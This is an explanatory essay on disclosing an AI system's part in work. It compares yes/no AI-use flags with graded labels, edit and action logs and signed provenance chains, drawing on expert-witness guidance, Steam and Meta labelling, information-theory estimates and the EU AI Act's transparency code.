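# Yes/no AI-use flags and fuller records of what an AI system did

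## What can be disclosed about an AI system's part in a piece of work?

AI disclosure means telling people what part an AI system played in making something, such as a report, a photograph, a court filing or a loan decision. It can be a single sentence at the foot of a page, or a technical record of everything the system received and produced. Courts, professional bodies and governments have written very different rules on what to disclose, partly because they had different readers in mind. For example, a client wants to know whether to act on a report, while a judge may care more about whose opinion it is.

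Two terms from the EU's AI Act help keep track of who holds the information. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) covers the transparency duties that both have had since 2 August 2026.

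### One report, five disclosures

Suppose a retaining wall behind a row of houses collapses after a wet winter. The homeowners sue the builder, and their solicitor hires an engineer as an expert witness to give the court an independent opinion on why the wall failed. The engineer uploads the borehole records, rainfall data and original drawings to an AI system, which summarises them, runs a stability calculation and drafts most of a thirty-page report. The system uses a soil strength from the wrong borehole in its calculation, which makes the wall appear safe. The engineer notices the error, corrects the figure, reruns the calculation, rewrites the conclusion and signs the report. The company that sells the AI system is the provider, the engineer's firm is the deployer, and the homeowners, the builder and the court are neither.

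The shortest disclosure the engineer could add is an AI-use flag, a yes/no statement such as "I used AI in preparing this report." Some American courts ask for a similar notice on filings, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales. The engineer's flag would be true, but its wording would be the same if the wrong borehole had gone unnoticed.

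A graded label is still short but has more than two values. The grades might reflect how much of the work AI did ("mostly AI-drafted"), who reviewed it ("expert-reviewed"), how sure the labeller is that AI was involved, or how risky the use was. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is meant for people in the engineer's position. It sorts uses into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited, according to New Law Journal's *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (2026). Drafting the section on why the wall fell would rank well above correcting spelling, which would be near the bottom of any such scale.

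The engineer could also point readers to the provider's model card or system card. A model card is a document in which a model's developer describes its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document about a released AI system that also covers its safeguards and safety tests. Readers might learn from the card how the system did on technical questions in general, or that the provider advises against relying on its calculations. The provider wrote the card before the work on this wall, so it doesn't cover what the system did there.

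An edit log records who or what wrote and changed each part of a document. For this report, it would show that the AI system wrote the paragraph on soil strength and that the engineer later replaced the figure. An action log records the AI system's run: the files that went in, the tools the system called, what came out, and where a human approved a step. Both are event records, which cover what happened on one occasion. The builder's lawyers could see the correction in the edit log, but they might have to guess at its cause without the action log, which would show them the borehole file the system opened.

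The last kind of record is a signed chain of custody, which shows where an item came from and who held or changed it. Each holder's software attaches a digital signature to the file as it stood at that point. If someone alters the file later, it no longer matches the signature, so the tampering can be detected. The chain for the report could run from the laboratory's borehole data, through the AI system's draft, to the version that reached the court.

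A verification statement can accompany any of the five. In it, a named person says what they checked and how, with or without mentioning AI. An example is "I compared every soil value in section 4 with the laboratory sheets."

### Three distinctions

Facts about an AI system in general are easy to confuse with facts about one use of it. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the AI standard of the surveyors' professional body, RICS, separates the two. Before a firm buys an AI system that will materially affect its services, it must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the accuracy and diversity of the training data and the extent of the supplier's liability. The answers apply to every job on which the firm uses the system. When the firm means to use a particular output, it must also record a decision on that output's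 reliability, including the assumptions behind the decision, each area of concern and the reason for it, whether anything could lessen the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output.

Even when the answers to the first set of questions are excellent, the system may have used a soil value from the wrong borehole, and a mediocre system may get this particular wall right. General facts about a system give a reader a starting expectation, which is useful when nothing else is available. Where a firm produces AI outputs in bulk, RICS accepts random checks on a sample in place of a written decision on each one, so the evidence is more specific than general facts about the system but less specific than a record of each output.

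A declaration, however long, also differs from a record that someone else can check. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute's report for the American engineering industry, includes a transparency statement that AI tools supported the qualitative analysis, the organisation of findings and the editorial drafting, while the conclusions are the author's own judgement and responsibility. This is much more informative than a yes/no flag and may well be entirely accurate, but a reader has only the author's word for it.

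The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes a family case from Cornwall in which an independent social worker gave expert evidence. In answer to questions, she told the court that she had made only limited use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that the analysis was her own. She also said that she had checked the reports and took responsibility for everything in them. Her later reports contained what look like the assistant's remarks to its user, including one that recommended a version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". These remarks were in effect part of an edit log, left in by accident. According to So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it considerable weight.

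Records differ in how far an outsider can check them. An edit log that the engineer can rewrite without anyone noticing is closer to a declaration. Experts' own notes fall between a declaration and a record that an outsider can check. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* describes advice to keep a written record of the key steps in using a tool, which another party could at least ask to see and compare with the report. The table classifies the five disclosures by both distinctions.

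| Disclosure | Who makes it | What it concerns | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-use flag | The engineer | This report | Rarely, and only against traces left elsewhere |
| Graded label | The engineer or the firm | This report | Rarely, and people may also dispute the grade |
| System card | The provider | The system in general | In part, by testing the system again |
| Edit log | Writing software | This report | Yes, if the engineer could not alter the log |
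| Signed chain of custody | Each holder of the file | The report and its source files | Yes as to origin and changes, no as to whether the content is right |

Finally, judging whether work is reliable is a different task from deciding who is responsible for it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* illustrates the difference with a case considered by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). An engineer had used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of design documents for the same client. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the designs only a cursory look. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

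The same engineer had put a professional seal on both documents, so responsibility for them was the same. An AI-use flag would also have been identical on both. The sound document differed from the dangerous one in how it had been checked, which neither a seal nor a flag records. An honest verification statement would have helped the client. An action log might have revealed another problem that troubled the board: the engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI tool, apparently without permission. The engineer has to answer for that, although it has no bearing on whether the report was accurate.

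### Three readers

Disclosures about the retaining wall would reach people with different decisions to make. The user is whoever relies on the work, in this case the homeowners and their solicitor. They have to decide whether to press the claim based on the report, and perhaps whether to pay for a second opinion. They may spend an evening on the question. They can compel very little beyond what their contract with the engineer provides, although they can refuse to go on without an answer. Clients of RICS-regulated firms are better placed because, under Pullinger and Rowlands, those firms must supply written information if a client knows enough to ask for it. That information includes the AI system's limits and the firm's decisions about the reliability of the system's output.

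An auditor examines how work gets done, usually across many pieces of it. The auditor could be the firm's own quality reviewer, its insurer, a professional body or a regulator. They decide whether the firm's routine use of AI is sound and whether this report followed that routine, and may have days or weeks to do so. Auditors can demand what a contract, a membership rule or a statute entitles them to, which tends to mean the deployer's papers. For a surveying firm, those would include a register of the AI systems in use and a risk register that staff update at least quarterly. Information from the provider is harder to get. The RICS standard allows for suppliers that give little or no information and requires firms to record the gap as a risk, so an auditor may find only a record of what the supplier did not disclose.

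The court has to decide how much weight to give the engineer's opinion and, if something has gone badly wrong, who should bear the consequences. It may have months before the hearing but only hours with the engineer in the witness box. The opposing side helps it, since the builder's lawyers have every reason to look for the wrong borehole. The court also has much stronger powers than the other two. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, warns that undisclosed or improper AI use may lead to intrusive disclosure orders, or to an expert's evidence being given less weight or excluded altogether.

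Those powers apply only to records that exist. The Transparency Project describes a worry that when AI tools transcribe social workers' meetings, the original audio will no longer be available months later, when the social worker has to give evidence from the written version. In *Godwin v Godwin*, an English case summarised by the law firm CMS, the judge could not be sure how the witnesses had used ChatGPT or whether their statements were in their own words, and so treated the evidence with caution. Without a record, a court can still give evidence less weight, but it cannot find out how the tool was used, and a witness who used it harmlessly may lose credibility along with one who did not.

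### The case for asking only for a name

Disclosure may be unnecessary when someone already takes responsibility for the work. A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for every line, whether it came from a junior colleague, a template or a chatbot. On this view, the reader should ask who is responsible rather than whether AI was used. The Civil Justice Council took that position on legal argument in its consultation paper and gave practical reasons. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used it. A duty to disclose would require a distinction between uses that count and uses that do not. Statements about AI could lead to further questions and delay, and naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool. The council also asked whether there is any need to enquire further when a translator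 is willing to sign for the accuracy of a translation.

Engineering bodies have tended to take a similar view. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. NSPE's ethics board concluded that an engineer has no professional or ethical duty to tell a client about AI use unless the contract requires it. The ethics board seems to have had mixed views, though, because in its discussion it also describes AI as having fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure".

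The argument is strongest when the signatory could lose a licence and the reader can check the work from the document itself. Lawyers' citations largely meet both conditions, because a judge can look up a case and a regulator can discipline a lawyer who invented one. An expert's report meets only the first. A court needs an engineer because it cannot work out for itself why a wall fell, and it is weighing the engineer's own judgement. Martin Burns, who heads research on dispute resolution at RICS, says it would be inappropriate for an expert to submit an AI-written report without going through it to make sure that it reflects their honest opinion. By signing, the expert promises that it does, but the signature gives the court no way to test that promise. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the final English proposals treat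 the two groups differently. Lawyers would be responsible for their documents without a general duty to declare AI use, while experts would have to declare it where it has shaped the substance.

American engineers may seal only work they were in "responsible charge" of, and under NSPE's definition an engineer who only reviews someone else's finished drawings does not qualify. The ethics board found that the engineer with the faulty designs had failed that test. It could do so because it knew how the designs had been produced and how briefly the engineer had looked at them. The seal could not have shown this, because it was the same as on any other drawing.

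## How much does a yes/no flag tell its reader?

The engineer in the retaining-wall case could write an AI-use flag in ten seconds, and the homeowners could read it in two. An action log of the same job might run to hundreds of pages and need a specialist to follow it. A flag also requires no new software, so a sole practitioner can comply as easily as a large firm.

Flags are also easy to write into law. A rule requiring people to state whether they used AI fits in one sentence, as does the declaration that Canada's Federal Court requires, and a clerk can see at a glance whether a filing includes the declaration. If the rule required adequate records instead, people would argue about what is adequate.

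Flags are also easy to count, because everyone answers the same question in the same form. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024, and it shows much of each disclosure on the game's page. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz recorded which of 53,597 games carried a disclosure. An auditor could do a similar count of flags on a firm's reports, but getting the same count from free-form logs would take far longer.

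Flags have a downside for the people who make them. Tim Sweeney says that Steam's AI disclosure requirement makes success much harder for developers, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Sweeney has an interest in the matter because his company, Epic Games, runs a rival store, but he may be right about the effect. Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* summarises a mid-2026 survey of about 3,800 committed Steam users, in which 31% viewed AI disclosures negatively and some said they would refuse to buy games that carry them.

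Perhaps the best argument for flags is that they alert readers to check, but the evidence on how often people do so is discouraging. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed its "AI info" label over a trillion times, and users clicked on it or took some other action over 60 million times, or about six times per 100,000 views. The rate on Facebook was about seven. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on screen, so many of these people were probably scrolling past, and someone can look harder at a picture without clicking on anything. Game buyers, who are about to spend money, are more attentive, but 10.9% of those surveyed never read Steam's AI disclosures and another 44.7% only glance at them, according to WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games*. A judge has much more reason to follow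 up a flag than either group, so these figures are limited evidence about courts.

### A thousand court filings

Suppose a judge does take every flag seriously. The court receives 1,000 filings, and some contain a serious fault, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Lawyers used AI for 600 of the filings and checked the AI's work in 400 of those. The table gives a fault rate for each group. The rates are invented, and everyone in the example tells the truth.

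| Filings | Number | Fault rate | Faulty filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used, work checked | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| AI used, work not checked | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| No AI used | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| All filings | 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 |

Before reading any disclosure, the judge should estimate a 3.2% chance that a filing is faulty. A flag raises that estimate only to 4%, since 24 of the 600 flagged filings are faulty, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2%. A statement of whether anyone checked the AI's work changes the estimate for an AI-assisted filing more, to 1% if someone did and 10% if no one did.

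This matters if the court's staff have time to examine only 200 filings. They can expect to catch about six of the 32 faulty ones if they choose at random, eight if they choose from the flagged filings, and 20 if they choose the 200 that nobody checked. Few lawyers would volunteer that they had skipped the checking, but if a rule requires them to state what they checked, they have to do the work, admit that they didn't, or lie.

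The judge also can't interpret the flag without knowing how many lawyers check. If they had checked all 600 AI-assisted filings, 1% would be faulty, and a flag would be a mildly good sign. If they had checked none, 10% would be faulty. If they had checked around 533, AI-assisted filings would be faulty as often as the others, and the flag would have no bearing on faults.

### Less information as AI spreads

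Information theory puts a limit on what a reader can learn from any yes/no answer. If a share *p* of filings carry a "yes", the average information in the answer, known as its entropy, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The formula averages how surprising each answer is, weighted by how often that answer comes up. The result is in bits, and one bit is what someone learns from the toss of a fair coin. When 60% of filings use AI, a truthful flag carries 0.97 bits on average. At 95% it carries 0.29 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. A "no" at 99% would carry 6.6 bits, but only one filing in a hundred would have it.

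These figures are upper limits, because they measure what the reader learns about whether AI was used, and the reader will usually learn much less about anything else. In the example, the judge begins with about 0.20 bits of uncertainty over whether a filing is faulty. The flag removes about 0.002 bits. A disclosure that also separates checked from unchecked AI work removes about 0.02 bits, roughly nine times as much, but most of the uncertainty remains.

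Software is already well past the halfway mark on this curve. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because they chose to take part and mostly heard of the survey through Stack Overflow. The survey also counts developers rather than programs. If 79% of developers use AI, and each developer's use is independent of the others', about 96% of two-person projects include at least one AI user, and a flag on two-person projects would carry only about 0.26 bits. Colleagues tend to share tools, so the true share of such projects with an AI user is probably somewhat lower.

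AI use is more common in scientific writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined almost 1.2 million open-access papers for 379 words that had become much more common since ChatGPT's release. They projected the 2018–2022 trend forward and compared it with what was published. For example, the trend predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these", but 50% did. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least a quarter of all abstracts must have had AI help to produce that gap. They got a tighter estimate of 89% for full papers by repeating the calculation with large groups of words. The method assumes that people haven't started using words common in AI writing more often themselves, which would inflate the result. The researchers think any such effect is smaller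 and slower than that of direct AI editing.

Countries differ widely from the average. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 28% for papers from the UK, a figure that may be too low, and 85% for those from South Korea. Their combined estimate is 37% for countries with mostly native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. A truthful flag on a biomedical paper might therefore indicate the author's first language better than it indicates the quality of the research.

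On Steam, 12% of the games released in 2024 carried an AI disclosure, compared with over 41% of those released in 2026 up to the start of December, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*.

| Kind of work | Share with AI use or a flag | Most a yes/no answer can carry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam games, 2024 | 12% | 0.53 bits | GamesRadar+ |
| Steam games, 2026 | 41% | 0.98 bits | GamesRadar+ |
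| Software developers, 2023 | 44% | 0.99 bits | Stack Overflow |
| Software developers, 2025 | 79% | 0.74 bits | Stack Overflow |
| Biomedical papers, 2024 | 52% | 1.00 bits | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% | 0.50 bits | Holzwarth and colleagues |

An AI-use flag on a Steam game is now about as informative as a yes/no answer can be. For biomedical papers, the most information a flag could provide peaked in 2024 and had halved by the end of 2025.

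### Does correcting grammar count?

All these percentages depend on what counts as using AI. Suppose 350 of the 400 lawyers in the "no AI" group had run their filings through an AI grammar checker, and the court's rule covers grammar checkers. The flag now covers 950 filings, 31 of them faulty, so the judge's estimate of the chance that a flagged filing is faulty rises from 3.2% to 3.3%. The ceiling drops from 0.97 bits to 0.29, although nothing about the filings has changed.

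The amount of text a flag covers has a similar effect. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 89% of full papers in December 2025, but in only 32% of short passages from methods sections and 68% of those from discussions. A journal that asked about the whole paper would get a "yes" from nearly everyone, including authors who wrote the methods section without AI.

Meta ran into the threshold problem in May 2024, when it began labeling images, video and audio "Made with AI". It relied on people's disclosures and on industry-standard AI indicators it detected in the content. Photographers soon found the label on ordinary photographs. In PetaPixel's tests, using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer,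 found it on a 40-year-old film photograph of a basketball game. He suspected Adobe's cropping tool, according to a Verge story reposted by APH Networks.

On 1 July 2024 Meta announced that it would change the wording to "AI info", which users could click for more detail. The new wording no longer implied that AI had made Souza's photograph, but a retouched picture and a wholly generated one could still carry the same label. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) argued that the new label would still seem to punish photographers who use Photoshop more than people who generate entire images. Meta now labels advertisements that its own AI features created in full or "materially edited", and exempts resizing and colour correction. This distinction is more sensible, though someone still has to decide which edits are material.

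Meta's "AI info" label originated in a case that involved no AI, a clip of President Biden with his granddaughter that someone had looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not break Meta's rules, because those covered only AI alterations, and recommended labels for misleading media. A truthful AI-use flag on that clip would have been "no". In March 2026 the board considered the opposite kind of case, a fabricated video of an attack on Israel. According to Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the board asked Meta to use its "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels more often and more consistently. In May Meta replied that it was assessing whether this was feasible. "AI info" alone doesn't help a viewer tell a faked missile strike from a retouched holiday photograph.

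Valve has changed its threshold more openly. The earlier wording of its *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, covered any content, including art, code and sound, that they had created with the help of AI tools. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* lists some awkward cases that this wording, read literally, would have covered, such as a few code snippets from Claude, a marketing spreadsheet made with ChatGPT, or generative fill in concept art that no player would see.

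In January 2026 Valve revised the form to focus on content that ships with the game and is "consumed by players", along with the store page and marketing materials. The form no longer focuses on efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools, such as coding assistants. Sweeney had argued in November 2025 that an AI tag makes no sense because nearly all future production will involve AI. If coding help counts, the entropy calculation supports his argument, since almost every game would end up with the same tag. By leaving such tools out, Valve kept the flag informative for longer. The narrower rule is probably also easier to enforce. Valve said in November 2026 that its reviewers check before release whether developers have disclosed AI use properly. A reviewer can at least look at a game's artwork, but the finished game gives little sign of whether AI wrote its code.

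The new threshold left out information that many people wanted. In a survey of 826 people in the games industry, 48.7% disagreed with limiting disclosure to content that players consume and 32.1% agreed, according to PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think*. About 56% of the Steam users in the mid-2026 survey also wanted developers to disclose their use of AI coding tools. A single threshold may not suit everyone, because a player worried about illustrators' jobs and one worried about buggy code need different thresholds.

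Even with a well-chosen threshold, a yes/no flag gives very different games the same label. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorted the descriptions that developers of 18,364 released games had written alongside their flags. Two-dimensional images appeared in 65.6% of them, translation in 17.0% and code in 13.9%, with some games in several categories, while 6.3% named no specific use. A buyer who sees only the flag cannot tell a game with machine-translated menus from one whose images were all AI-generated. Only 28.4% of the industry respondents thought a simple yes or no was enough, while 51.9% favoured a checklist of uses and 13.7% wanted a full and detailed disclosure. Adding categories is the obvious remedy, although the EU's drafters proposed some for AI-generated content and then dropped them.

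### When yes or no is enough

The judge with 1,000 filings wants to know whether the work is sound, and AI use is only a clue to that. Other readers care about AI use itself. Someone who refuses on principle to buy AI-made art can decide from the flag alone, without knowing any error rates, as long as the flag's threshold for AI use matches what they object to.

People talking to a machine are in a similar position. Someone typing to a customer-service agent or a companion app may decide what to confide, whether to ask for a human and how much weight to give a promise based only on whether they are talking to an AI. A detailed log of the system's run would add little to those decisions. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The exception fits the entropy calculation, because an answer that everyone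 expects carries almost no information. The threshold problem returns if a human agent sends replies that an AI system drafted, but most conversations are easier to classify than most documents.

A flag can also be useful when "yes" is rare but leads to a particular action. Since 2024, Steam's form has asked separately about AI content generated during play, and the 2026 revision kept the question, according to PC Gamer. We Love It counted 410 released games with such a feature, about 0.3% of its catalogue, so the answer carries only about 0.03 bits on average. But entropy doesn't measure the consequences of an answer. A developer who answers "yes" must describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing illegal content, and Valve does not accept adult-only sexual content generated during play. Players have a button for reporting illegal output.

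If nearly all lawyers used AI, a flag for AI use would appear on almost every court filing, and a clerk who checked every flagged filing would have to check nearly all of them.

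## Can degrees of AI involvement be labelled consistently?

A label with more than two values could help that clerk decide which filings to open first, as long as different lawyers would give the same filing the same grade. Getting lawyers to grade consistently is hard, partly because "how much AI" can mean several things.

### What the grades measure

The most obvious scale measures how much of the work AI did. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose three levels for mathematical results: primarily human, human–AI collaboration and essentially autonomous. They rate a result's mathematical significance separately, so that a minor result AI found alone doesn't look like a breakthrough. They also propose interaction cards, which set out the important exchanges between the mathematicians and the system, so readers can compare the assigned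 level with the card.

Other schemes list the tasks AI performed and give no overall grade. DDEX, a standards body for music data, developed a format for AI credits that Spotify said in September 2025 it would support. The credits can show whether AI had a part in the vocals, instrumentation or post-production, so nobody has to decide whether a song with a human singer and AI drums is "an AI song". Weaver's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* (2024) provides headings for tasks in research and education, such as data analysis and editing, and authors fill in only those that apply. *AI Usage Cards* (2023), by Wahle and colleagues, also covers a project stage by stage, but it has authors report what they did to reduce AI errors and confirm that they verified the AI's contributions as well.

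China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, grade content by the strength of the evidence that AI generated it. If the file's metadata shows that it is AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata shows nothing but the user declares AI use, the platform applies a weaker label, that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. These labels don't measure how much AI was used. A wholly generated video with no metadata might be labelled only as suspected, while a lightly altered photograph with metadata is labelled as AI-generated.

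Labels can also reflect how much harm an error would cause, as the Academy of Experts' risk categories do. On that scale, one soil value in the retaining-wall report matters more than twenty pages of site history. Finally, a label can depend on whether a person reviewed the result, the approach the EU chose for text.

Some schemes combine these scales. The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) has four levels of automation. Correcting grammar is minimal, redrafting a passage longer than a sentence is low, drafting whole sections of a paper is moderate, and generating synthetic data is high. Summarising earlier literature is moderate if a person reviews the summary and high if nobody does, although the AI does the same work in both cases.

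Rochester uses a single level, which combines how much AI did with how much a person checked, to decide how much a researcher should disclose. For low to moderate assistance, it recommends a short statement of the tool, the task and how the researcher changed the output. For high assistance, it recommends a lab notebook with the prompts, context documents, outputs, model versions and times. Combining the two measures makes sense for this purpose because unreviewed work carries more risk, which justifies a fuller record. But a reader who sees only "high" can't tell whether AI did a great deal or a person checked very little.

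### The EU's two categories

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label deepfakes and some published text. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The text rule covers writing that informs the public on matters of public interest. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply.

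*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that deployers who signed the code should sort this content into two categories. Content was "fully AI-generated" if the system produced it autonomously, without authentic human-authored content. It was "AI-assisted" if it mixed human and AI work and the AI affected the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone, or substantially affected the content of a text. The examples ranged from replacing someone's face to removing background noise so that an interviewee seemed to be elsewhere.

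The drafters wanted the eventual EU icon to let people distinguish "different degrees of deceitful content". The two categories were badly suited to that because they mostly measure how much AI did. A small edit that reverses what someone said in a real interview is more deceitful than a fully generated article that is accurate.

The second draft, in March 2026, dropped the categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) describes them as "completely removed" and says the revision as a whole was meant to give signatories more flexibility and reduce their compliance burden. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that elements of the first draft that went beyond the Act had become voluntary. The categories were probably among these elements, since Article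 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, but not to what degree.

The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) argues that sorting content would have been a significant and continuing burden. The newsletter aicentral's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* is less charitable, arguing that the Commission tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the regime, then removed the definition. It gives the example of a photographer who removes a power line from a landscape and a propagandist who generates a fake picture of a politician. Both use generative AI, and any rule has to draw a line between them. The two explanations can both be true, because companies would have to spend more time applying a category that is hard to define.

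Some people had liked the categories. Miotto and Helberger, two academics who commented on the first draft, argued that a plain "AI-generated" label may lead people to assume that AI made everything. They also wanted labels to describe how the publisher used AI and what safeguards it had, so that a label would be more than a warning.

The human rights organisation WITNESS objected that the second draft removed the definitions but still called for labels such as "Made by AI" and "Manipulated with AI". Each company would have to decide what the words meant, so the same video could have different labels on different platforms. WITNESS thought the drafters should commit either to a single neutral icon that leads to details of how the content was made, or to categories with shared rules for when each applies. Companies could adopt the icon quickly because nobody has to agree on categories, but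 people have to click to see the details, and very few clicked on Meta's label. Categories are visible at once, but someone has to write and maintain the rules.

The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), came out on 10 June. It has three icons: "AI generated" for fully generated content, "AI modified" for partly altered content, and a plain "AI" to which deployers can add their own wording or a link to more information. Deployers can use an equivalent label instead of these icons. In user tests in several member states, icons with a clear text label such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The code also drops the idea of grading deceit, as its labels are meant to tell people about the content's artificial origin or AI's role in altering it, not whether it is trustworthy.

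The two worded icons resemble the old categories but come without the old list of examples. The code leaves a task force to work towards common ways of describing the type of AI involvement. Until those exist, WITNESS's objection largely stands. The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the deployers' section, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and the European Court of Auditors, and each could draw the line between "generated" and "modified" in a different place.

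Broadcasters were more worried about the number of labels. In *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), the European Broadcasting Union argued that the Commission's draft guidelines defined deepfakes too broadly. It warned that its members might have to label large amounts of content that deceives nobody, and that audiences would stop noticing the labels. Better categories wouldn't solve that problem, because it comes from the threshold for requiring any label.

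### Text that a person has reviewed

A text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act doesn't define these terms in detail, so how they apply depends largely on the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July.

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and actually uses it. Correcting spelling or grammar does not qualify, nor does automated review, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer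 applies.

Two of these requirements were new in the July version. The European Commission's May draft (2026) mentioned fact-checking only as part of editorial control and had no rule on AI changes after sign-off. The July version is stricter, and it is easier to apply because establishing whether someone checked the facts is simpler than establishing whether they engaged with the substance.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must be ultimately legally responsible for the publication, and the guidelines recommend making their identity and contact details easy for the public to find. An AI-generated storm or flood warning would be exempt from labelling if a public official approved it and the civil protection agency took responsibility. AI-generated articles would need a label if another AI system edited them and a person checked only the grammar. So would a self-published climate book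 that nobody had reviewed.

The rule applies only to text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read. It does not cover a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client or an internal company document, and in all likelihood it does not cover an expert report that goes only to the parties and the court. Many of the documents that auditors and courts care about most therefore need no label under Article 50(4), regardless of who reviewed them.

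For published text, the exemption makes the label much more informative than an ordinary AI-use flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 court filings, a similar rule would label only the 200 AI-assisted filings that nobody checked. Of those, 10% are faulty, compared with 1.5% of the other 800. With an AI-use flag, the rates were 4% for flagged filings and 2% for the rest. The advantage shrinks if people also label work that they have checked. If half of the 400 checked filings were labelled too, the fault rate among labelled filings would fall to 5.5%. Readers also benefit only if they know about the exemption, and they can't tell from an icon that reads "AI generated" that the text may have had no human review.

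An unlabelled article is harder to interpret. It may have been produced without AI, or with AI and a careful editor, or its publisher may have ignored the rule. A record of the review would let an auditor tell the last two cases apart. In the first draft of the code, Bontcheva and colleagues asked publishers relying on the exemption to record the date of review and approval and keep a reference to the approved version, such as a file name.

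The final code requires neither. Signatories without existing editorial procedures must name the person or body responsible and describe their review staff and procedures, but they don't have to document individual reviews. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists this among the clarifications in the final text. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on those.

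The official reasons for this are general. The Act requires review and responsibility but does not mention keeping a record of each review, and the code adds no obligations beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page. The drafters also wanted to keep the burden proportionate to a publisher's size and to protect editorial independence. A newsroom that publishes hundreds of short items a day could reasonably object to logging every one, although many publishing systems already store the date and the approved version.

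The July guidelines made the missing record more important. To check whether AI changed an article after the editor approved it, an auditor needs the approved version and the approval date, the two items the code had dropped a month earlier. A publisher can still keep them voluntarily, and probably should if it expects a dispute.

### One report under five schemes

Suppose the retaining wall stood in Ireland, and the engineer's firm published the report on its website because other walls in the area might be unsafe. The table compares the report that the engineer corrected and signed with the AI system's original draft, published without anyone reading it. Rochester and Google DeepMind designed their levels for research, so the table applies them by analogy. The first row leaves out the exemption for reviewed text, which the first draft of the code also allowed.

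| Scheme | What it grades | Signed report | Unread AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the EU code | How much AI did | AI-assisted | Fully AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| Article 50(4) | Whether a person reviewed it | No label, if the engineer checked the facts throughout | Label required |
| Rochester | The task and whether a person reviewed it | Moderate | High |
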